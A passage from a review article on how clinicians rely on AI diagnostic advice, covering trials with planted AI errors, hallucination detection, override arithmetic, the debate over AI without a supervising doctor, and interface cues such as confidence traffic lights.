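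Both estimates rest on assumptions that could be wrong. A physician who caught one error might have become suspicious and rejected good advice in the next case. Some of the drop in performance would then have come from the unaltered cases, and the drop on the flawed ones would be smaller.

The choice of control group limits the conclusion more seriously. The control physicians received error-free advice, so the trial compares AI that is sometimes wrong with AI that is always right, not with no AI. If physicians working alone would also have named the right diagnosis in 62% of the three altered cases, the errors would have done no harm, and the whole gap would reflect the benefit of correct advice to the control group. If they would have managed 85% alone, most of the gap would be harm. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and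 clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from trials without the necessary comparison as a "signal", meaning that they suggest a hypothesis but don't settle it.

The trial can't show whether AI literacy training reduces automation bias, because all 44 physicians had the training and there was no untrained group for comparison. Ashoo writes that the trial found training made no difference, but training might have halved the bias. After 20 hours of training, there was still a large gap between the trial's two groups, even though nobody required the physicians to use the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a possible remedy.

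The grading method probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, because a simpler measure, whether the first-choice diagnosis was right, showed an even larger difference. The grading may still have favoured the hypothesis. The registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes a rubric designed specifically to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, which might penalise a repeated error more heavily than ordinary marking would.

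### Finding errors when asked to look

A physician working on a case has other tasks besides looking for mistakes in AI advice. Two studies measured how well junior clinicians could recognise mistakes in GPT-4o's output.

In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that used simulated encounters, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none, according to Ashoo. They did no better when the stakes were higher. This is discouraging, because hospitals might hope that clinicians will read more carefully when a mistake could kill. The detection rate is more informative alongside the number of correct statements that clinicians wrongly flagged, because a clinician who flagged every sentence would detect every error without helping anyone.

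In *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), Zhou and colleagues showed 137 general practice trainees in China GPT-4o's answers to exam questions, with explanations. Half were sound, and half contained an error in the answer, the explanation or both. The trainees marked each one as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The median trainee accepted 86% of the sound answers and 74% of the flawed ones. Overall accuracy was 55%, only slightly better than chance.

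The researchers summarised this with a measure called $d'$ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general tendency to say "correct":

$$d' = z(\text{share of sound answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of flawed answers accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A trainee who accepts both kinds of answer equally often has a $d'$ of 0, whether she accepts most answers or few. The median rates give a $d'$ of 1.08 − 0.64 = 0.44, and Zhou and colleagues report an average of 0.39 across trainees. Under the usual assumptions, a $d'$ of 0.39 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, close to the 0.6 that Naderi and colleagues found for the stated confidence of the best-calibrated models they tested. The trainees were therefore about as good at spotting GPT-4o's errors as models of that generation were at spotting their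 own, although the questions were different.

These trainees were 26 years old on average, and 35% had never used AI, so experienced doctors would probably do better. The trainees were least accurate on the section built from clinical cases. GPT-4o also did worst there, with 44.2% of its answers correct after expert review. A new doctor who uses such a model for her hardest cases would therefore see more errors and recognise fewer of them.

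### Students and misleading explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive explanations affect people with little knowledge to check them against. They gave 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam to 111 medical students who hadn't yet started their main clinical rotations. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones of similar length and format. Many of the misleading explanations started from accurate premises but reached a wrong answer. AACE Endocrine AI, a news service for endocrinologists, reports the results.

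| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the promoted wrong option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The evidence of harm is convincing. Students without an explanation scored about as well as they would have by guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall, and the drop from 21% to 9% understates the effect. A better measure, which combines the first two rows, is how often students chose the wrong option that the misleading explanation promoted. They did so in about 64% of all answers in the misleading group (0.91 × 0.70), compared with about 20% in the group without explanations.

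The finding that correct explanations didn't help is harder to believe. The students plainly followed the misleading explanations. If they had followed the correct ones as readily, they would have got most of the questions right, yet they scored 23%. The correct explanations may not have pointed as clearly to a single option, in which case the difference between harm and benefit would come largely from how the researchers wrote the explanations. The published text is also an early version that the journal had not finished editing.

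In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason: students learn less from a fluent, finished answer than from working through the case. They also point out that Teng's trial was an artificial test with no supervisor. Other students have gained from AI, so Teng's trial doesn't show that correct AI advice is no help to beginners. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the LLM alone.

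The effect on confidence may matter more than the effect on accuracy. Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount. With correct explanations, the students were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but with misleading explanations that difference disappeared. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a similar pattern in clinicians who used a decision-support system for autism. They made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident when using the system, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence didn't vary with whether the system was correct. Doctors therefore can't treat feeling surer after reading an AI's explanation as evidence that the explanation is right.

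Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice, but how much depends on the task. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than the beginners did. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers greatly reduced the benefit. Junior doctors therefore gain the most from good advice, but bad advice probably also harms them the most. But *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, an October 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, found that 225 physicians made far more harmful decisions with harmful AI advice than with sound advice, and that experience did not clearly protect them.

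### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that these results should not be called automation bias, because wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. If a respected cardiologist says that a patient's pain is not from the heart, a junior doctor will often stop looking for a heart attack. On this view, the trials confirm what was already accepted, that bad information leads to bad diagnoses.

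The objection has a good deal of force, because even a doctor whose trust is perfectly calibrated will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose she is right with probability $p$ on her own, the advice is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the advice are

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p(1-a)}$$

If she is right 75% of the time and the advice 90%, the odds when they disagree are 0.225 to 0.075, or three to one, in favor of the advice. She should follow it, though one time in four she will give up a correct diagnosis by doing so. If the advice were right only half the time, the odds would be three to one against it, and she should keep her own diagnosis. The advice in the six cases of Qazi's trial was roughly that unreliable, but the physicians had trained on a tool that is usually right and presumably didn't know how many errors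 to expect. Following the advice may have been reasonable given what they knew, even though the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong so often.

Qazi's and Teng's trials don't fully support the term "automation bias", which implies that doctors trust machines too much. Neither trial gave two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI in one group and to a colleague in the other. If the AI group made more errors in such a comparison, the machine would be part of the explanation.

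Still, some evidence weakens the objection. If a colleague diagnosed pneumonia and cited the patient's bones as the reason, most doctors would begin to doubt him. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heat maps that highlighted much the same thing, but the maps barely helped. The clinicians may not have understood the maps, or they may have examined a machine's reasons less closely than they would a person's.

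The objection also doesn't solve the practical problem. Wrong advice from Jabbour's biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the same result in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, where incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. A missed heart attack harms the patient just as much even if a cardiologist could have caused the same mistake. Colleagues also differ from chatbots in ways that affect how much damage an error does. A doctor usually knows which colleagues are reliable on which subjects, and can hear hesitation in a voice. A model can also repeat an error to everyone who asks it a similar question, whereas a colleague's misconception reaches only the doctors who ask him.

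Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem right that the trials haven't shown that clinicians are more susceptible to wrong advice from AI than from other sources. A hospital doesn't need that comparison to know whether wrong AI advice is dangerous.

### Planted errors and written cases

Researchers deliberately put errors in the AI advice because natural errors are too rare and varied to study with a few dozen doctors. The error rates in these experiments are therefore far higher than a hospital would accept from a product.

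| Study | Share of AI advice that the researchers made wrong or biased |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions, after ten correct ones |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases with AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases |
| Teng and colleagues | All explanations in the misleading group |

The proportion determines whether AI looks helpful or harmful overall. If good advice raises accuracy by $g$ points, bad advice lowers it by $h$ points, and a share $w$ of the advice is bad, then

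$$\text{average change} = (1-w)\,g - w\,h$$

which is positive only when $w < g/(g+h)$. With Jabbour's figures for advice without heat maps, $g$ is 2.9 and $h$ is 11.3, so the break-even point is about 20%. At 50% bad advice, clinicians would lose an average of 4.2 points, and at 10% they would gain 1.5. The same experiment could thus support opposite headlines depending on how many bad predictions the researchers chose to include.

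The formula assumes that the harm from each error stays the same as errors become rarer, which may not be true. A doctor who sees an error in every second case has many chances to become suspicious, but one who has seen 200 good answers in a row may stop checking and could then be more likely to accept the next wrong answer. Lower error rates would then reduce the total harm by less than the formula predicts. A trial would need many more cases per doctor to measure this.

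Planted errors can also occur in easier cases than a model's own errors, which tend to occur in difficult cases where the doctor might have gone wrong without help. When researchers plant an error in a case that most doctors would have got right alone, the wrong advice can reduce accuracy more. However, an error in an easy case should be easier to notice.

Some studies avoid the problem by using the AI's own errors. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a randomised study from 2021, before LLMs were in common use, the AI's ten suggestions lacked the right diagnosis in eight of 16 cases. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial with radiologists, used advice from GPT-4 and left its errors and hallucinations in place, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*.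 This is closer to ordinary use, but the cases with wrong advice are then also the hard cases. A simple comparison between right and wrong advice therefore mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the case's difficulty.

Qazi's and Zhou's studies also used an old model, GPT-4o. That matters less for Qazi's trial, because the researchers decided what the wrong advice would be, but newer models' remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

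Written cases also have limits. Someone has already selected the relevant findings, and the doctor can't examine the patient again. She may take less care than usual because nobody suffers if she is wrong, or more because she knows she will be graded. The case also ends before a wrong diagnosis can be corrected or affect later care. In a hospital, a doctor who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia might correct the mistake the next morning, when a nurse reports that the antibiotics aren't working, but she might also cancel the scan that would have shown a clot.

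*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to practice, in which physicians received AI suggestions from voice-based software while they were still questioning a simulated patient. It also found a sign of overreliance. In a live consultation, a wrong suggestion can affect which questions the doctor asks next, and so which facts she learns.

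## When clinicians should override the AI, and when they do

A doctor who often overrides the AI will correct some of its errors and discard some of its right answers. Her overrides help overall only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In some experiments, clinicians discarded or missed so much good advice that the AI alone scored higher than they did.

### Four outcomes and two rates

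| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician accepts the advice | Good advice used | Overreliance |
| The clinician rejects the advice | Underreliance | Error caught |

The terms overreliance and underreliance follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The table doesn't show whether the advice changed anything. If a doctor has already diagnosed pneumonia and the AI agrees, accepting its answer adds nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two rates that depend on what the person thought first. Researchers record the doctor's answer before she sees the advice and again afterwards, and then calculate

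$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the ideal is 100% on both.

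Neither rate explains why a doctor made the wrong choice. She may follow the AI's advice too rarely, or often enough but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up these problems and can lead to contradictions. It proposes measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they can tell the cases apart. A hospital that encourages doctors to use the AI more might fix the first problem but not the second.

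### A thousand cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Both are right in 680 cases, only the AI in 170, only the doctor in 70, and neither in 80. Working alone, the doctor would get 750 right and the AI 850. The last two columns of this invented example show the results when the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right if the AI decides | Right if she discards 34 good answers | Right if she discards 51 good answers |
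|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 680 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Only the AI | 170 | 170 | 136 | 119 |
| Only the doctor | 70 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 858 | 841 |

In both columns she corrects 42 of the AI's 70 correctable errors, a self-reliance rate of 60%. When she also discards 34 of the 170 answers that only the AI got right, she finishes eight cases ahead of it. When she discards 51, she finishes nine behind. If $D$ is the number of cases where only the doctor is right and $A$ the number where only the AI is right, overriding helps when

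$$\text{self-reliance} \times D > (1 - \text{AI reliance}) \times A$$

With these numbers, her AI reliance has to be above about 75%.

In 240 cases, the clinician and the AI disagree and exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in 71% of those cases, so the clinician should override it only when she has a reason specific to the patient, such as a finding the AI never received.

Overriding gets harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose a newer model gets 920 of the 1,000 cases right and the doctor still gets 750, with only the doctor right in 20 cases and only the AI right in 190. If she still corrects 60% of the AI's errors in those 20 cases and accepts 80% of its good answers in those 190, she corrects 12 errors and discards 38 good answers, so the total falls from 920 to 894. She judges the AI's advice as well as before, but there are fewer errors for her to catch.

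The example counts every case equally, which a hospital shouldn't do. If the 42 corrected errors were torn aortas and the 51 discarded answers led only to unnecessary scans, 841 would be a much better result than 850. It also assumes that nobody finds the right diagnosis in the 80 cases where the doctor and the AI are both wrong. A disagreement might prompt the doctor to order another test and find it.

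### How often clinicians reject good advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured all of these outcomes with 223 dermatologists in 2023. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI rating and could change their own. The researchers had made the AI wrong on five of the images and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate.

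| Who was right at first | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Only the AI | 1,384 | 139 |
| Only the dermatologist | 569 | 487 |
| Neither | 546 | 3 |
| Total | 5,352 | 3,476 |

The dermatologists kept their own answer in 85.6% of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer in only 10.0% of the cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65% with the AI's advice, while following the AI every time would have given 79%. Compared with the AI alone, they corrected 487 errors but rejected 1,245 right answers.

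The scoring makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. A rating counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 25 to 55 on a melanoma still counted as wrong, though in a clinic she might well have taken a biopsy at 55. But most moved far less than that, and the average shift was about a tenth of the way from the dermatologist's own rating to the AI's.

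Knowing the AI's accuracy was evidently not enough for the dermatologists to calibrate their trust. They learned the right answers only at the end, so many may have assumed that they were more than 80% accurate themselves. If so, they misjudged their own accuracy more than the AI's. Those who trusted the system more were no better at telling its good advice from bad. They were more likely to switch to its right answers, but less likely to keep their own right answers when it was wrong.

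*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study published in October, found more acceptance. Its participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through an online panel, each judged 21 recommendations written by a language model, 11 of them deliberately wrong. After each judgment, they learned whether the recommendation was correct. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). The 112 rejections include 26 cases in which the participant did not answer within the 45-second limit. Excluding unrecorded answers, the rates were 51.7% and 13.1%.

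These participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They correctly accepted or rejected the advice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything. But that comparison depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the same people judged 1,000 recommendations from a system that was right 90% of the time, and their habits didn't change, they would catch 50 of the 100 errors and reject about 148 of the 900 right answers.

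Rejecting a right answer doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because the clinician may reach the same answer alone. Nobody in the pilot gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the pilot can't show how often that would happen or provide the two reliance rates. The panel company also didn't verify anyone's profession, and most participants were nurses, who don't usually make the diagnosis. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of them.

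The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. Küper's participants were specialists judging images in their own field, and they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Choudhury's participants were mostly generalists on this task, and they could accept the AI's answer with one click.

### Doctors who scored lower than the AI they were using

Many people in medical informatics long assumed that a person with a computer would do better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this the field's "fundamental theorem". *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that did most to challenge it. Fifty US physicians, half with GPT-4 and half without, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, graders who didn't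 know the source of each answer scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, with an interval from 2 to 30.

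The trial doesn't establish that the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-only runs and pasted in each case with its questions, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. Only eight of the 50 doctors used the chatbot at least weekly, and some may never have got a good answer from it. Sánchez notes that the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and dismissing suggestions that contradicted a first impression, remain untested. GPT-4's 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases. The scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a model can produce in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not bother to write.

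Doctors did better with the same model on treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 physicians on five vignettes with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for doctors without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (Cohen).

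The scoring may explain much of the contrast with the diagnostic trial. It gave points for every reasonable suggestion and took none away for wrong ones, so a doctor could add GPT-4's ideas to her own without having to choose between them. The researchers acknowledge that longer answers may have raised the scores of the doctors with AI. Those doctors also spent about two minutes more on each case, which might have helped by itself. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the type of task and the way doctors interacted with the model as other possible reasons for the contrast. "Matched" is a loose description, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it runs from −7 to 9 points.

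Later evidence suggests that the gap in the diagnostic trial can narrow. Cohen reports that when the same research group tested a version of GPT-4 set up for working with doctors, the doctors who used it averaged 82% to 85% and the AI alone averaged 87%, a difference that chance could explain. But in the randomised study by Wu and colleagues described earlier, physicians left out many good recommendations from GPT-5.4. That study provides more direct evidence of unused advice than the original trial, and it tested a much newer model.

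### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In a *JAMA* essay of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go beyond the claim that AI rivals doctors at five cognitive tasks. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is also better than a doctor using AI. If so, as AI improves, a doctor who checks its work would make care worse. They expect AI without a supervising doctor to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

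Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic is sound, because such an AI makes one error in 1,000 cases. If a doctor overrides it five times in those cases, at least four of the overrides replace or question a right answer.

Most of the studies in the essay compare AI with doctors working alone. For example, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another comparison, the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Even if those results are right, they don't show what happens when a doctor uses the AI.

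The essay's main source on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' $g$, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| Comparison | Average difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
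| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one experiment, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

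A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose a person keeps her own right answer 90% of the time when the AI is wrong, but switches to the AI's right answer only 40% of the time when she is wrong. In the 1,000 cases above, where the AI is more accurate, she finishes with 811 right, 39 fewer than the AI alone. If the numbers are reversed, and only she is right in 170 cases and only the AI in 70, she finishes with 861 right, 11 more than she would get alone. She favours her own opinion equally in both examples, but this helps when she is more accurate than the AI and hurts when she is less accurate. If this is the main cause, doctors could reduce the loss by deferring more often on tasks where the AI is clearly better, without being removed from the decision.

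The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that human review doesn't automatically make AI safer, but weaker evidence that it must make a good AI worse, because the result averages very different experiments, nearly all from before doctors used chatbots. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that physician–AI teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat whichever of the two did better alone. Those teams didn't necessarily do worse than the AI, though. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

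Two of the authors would profit if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Prasad replies on his blog that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a fair complaint about the journal, but it doesn't make this conflict of interest harmless. The conflict matters most in the choice of studies, because readers can check the cited figures. The authors set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their best-known example of doctors lowering an AI's score is the GPT-4 trial from 2023. Excluding old models is reasonable for judging how accurate AI is now, but the same rule should then exclude old evidence on how doctors work with AI.

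The American Medical Association disagrees with the whole approach. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. He added that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. A framework the association published that week with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's preferences and goals.

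Whyte's example is a poor rebuttal, because the essay's argument is about cognitive tasks and still leaves physical procedures to doctors. He also represents a profession whose income is at stake. A better objection, from the framework, is that scoring an AI at 850 out of 1,000 requires a right answer for each case, and many decisions don't have one. When two treatments are equally defensible, a doctor who overrides the AI because her patient fears surgery hasn't made an error, even if a scoring rubric would count it as one.

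Other critics question whether the evidence applies to real patients. Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, called the claim unproven because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't affect how often treatment failed. Better scores on paper, then, may not help patients. The trial doesn't refute Emanuel, though, because the clinicians in it were using the AI, and he argues that clinicians are the weaker part of that combination.

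A reader commenting under Prasad's post made what may be the best argument against the essay. In a vignette, somebody has already checked the facts and the doctor sees the same text as the AI, so she can't discover that the record is wrong. In a clinic, she can notice that the patient isn't taking a drug on the medication list, or that an old diagnosis was copied from another hospital's letter. A vignette may therefore greatly understate $D$, the number of cases in the earlier example where only the doctor is right. With $A$ at 170 and the doctor's worse performance (60% self-reliance and 70% AI reliance), overriding starts to help once $D$ passes 85.

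Both sides' arguments depend on $D$, which nobody seems to have measured in ordinary practice. Emanuel and his co-authors are right that hospitals should test whether human review improves a particular AI system instead of assuming it, but they haven't shown that removing the doctor would improve care. A convincing test would compare patients treated by AI alone, by doctors alone and by doctors using AI, and would count deaths and complications as well as correct diagnoses. Emanuel agrees that more studies in real clinics are needed, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back those studies.

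### Why doctors distrust the advice

The *JAMA* article's explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than a person. According to Medical Economics, this tendency appeared in about 75% of studies on the topic and was strongest among experts. The dermatologists' results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a general reluctance to take advice from anyone, since Küper's study had no group that received the same advice from a colleague.

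The tendency also varies with the situation. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes research in which people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but less so when they had even slight control over its output. In other research, people relied heavily on algorithmic advice, particularly outside their own field. A cardiologist may therefore override an AI too often when the question is about heart failure, but not often enough when it is about a rash.

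### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor can correct an AI's error only if she would have got the case right herself. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, her overrides will help less often. In the 1,000-case example, suppose she loses the ability to diagnose 20 of the 70 cases that only she got right. With her better rates, she now corrects 30 of the AI's errors and still discards 34 of its correct answers, so the total number of correct answers falls from 858, slightly better than the AI, to 846, slightly worse.

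The *JAMA* paper cites a 2025 study of endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it, and the endoscopists found precancerous growths less often afterwards. Because the study was observational, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is also a different skill from working out why a patient is breathless. The result is a good reason to look for skill loss in doctors who use chatbots, but it can't show that it occurs in them.

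In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, experienced staff who look for melanoma said they used AI only after making their own decision, partly because they worried about losing their skills. Some newer melanographers, who take and review images of skin lesions, said they regularly relied on the AI because they feared missing a cancer. These newer staff may never develop the skill, whereas an experienced doctor can at least notice that she has become less sure without the tool.

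### Who is liable

A doctor may also think about how her decision would look in court. If she rejects correct advice and the patient is harmed, the record may contain the warning she ignored, and fear of this would lead her to accept more advice. If she follows wrong advice, a lawyer can ask why she didn't check it, and fear of that would lead her to reject more. Neither fear has much to do with whether the advice is right for the patient.

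Owens reports that questions about who is liable for an AI's errors remain largely unaddressed. In the United States, the 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, holds physicians responsible for decisions they make with AI. Under that policy, a physician is responsible for wrongly overriding the AI as well as for wrongly accepting its answer, so the best protection is probably to record a reason based on the patient's own findings.

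Existing rules also affect whether a hospital can act on evidence that a doctor's overrides do more harm than good. Regulation and liability rules are based on the assumption that a person supervises the AI, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, as epocrates points out. A hospital might therefore keep a doctor in charge of a task the AI does better alone, so that somebody is responsible for the result. Public opinion may also favor keeping a doctor in charge. Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine".

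## Interfaces and workflows that change how clinicians rely on AI

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, yet they rejected most of its good advice. Besides reporting average accuracy, developers can design the software to flag doubtful answers, give reasons for its answers, require the doctor to answer first, or alert the doctor only when it finds a problem. Researchers have tested all four designs in randomised trials, mostly on written cases or images and once on real patients.

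### A warning light on doubtful answers

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. Their second trial, reported in June 2026, tested whether a warning could reduce that loss. Seventy-two physicians with training in LLMs diagnosed six vignettes and could open advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three vignettes. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each case.

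The light's color depended on the average of three models' ratings (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) of their confidence in the advice. According to the registry entry by Qazi and colleagues, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average 82% and give a red light. If the lowest rating were 75% instead, the average would be 87% and the light would be orange.

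The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract gives only this average over all six cases, though a hospital would want separate results for sound and flawed advice. The cues should help when the advice is wrong, but a red or orange light on good advice could lead a physician to discard it. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. If they lowered scores by 4 points on the cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the others by about 19.

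The balance of good and bad advice matters because the proportion of good advice will be much higher in hospitals than it was in the trial. In the invented example below, the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones.

| | 1,000 answers, half of them wrong | 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, advice wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Red light, advice right | 75 | 135 |
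| No red light, advice wrong | 100 | 20 |
| No red light, advice right | 425 | 765 |
| Share of red lights on wrong advice | 84% | 37% |

With the trial's mix of cases, a physician is usually right to trust the red light. On an ordinary ward, nearly two-thirds of the red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them. The 20 wrong answers without a red light are more dangerous, because a doctor may check them less carefully than she would if the system had no lights. Readers can't tell from the published average whether that happened.

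The light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes than it did in the trial, where the three models judged errors that people had planted. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistake, and the other two might share it, since models tend to make some of the same errors.

Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The dermatologists in Küper's study gained little from knowing an average, so the case-by-case signal probably helped more, but it requires three further ratings for every answer.

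### Reasons, lists and bare answers

An explanation could let a doctor judge an answer without relying on another model's rating. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. The 101 US radiologists in the study each assessed 20 short cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

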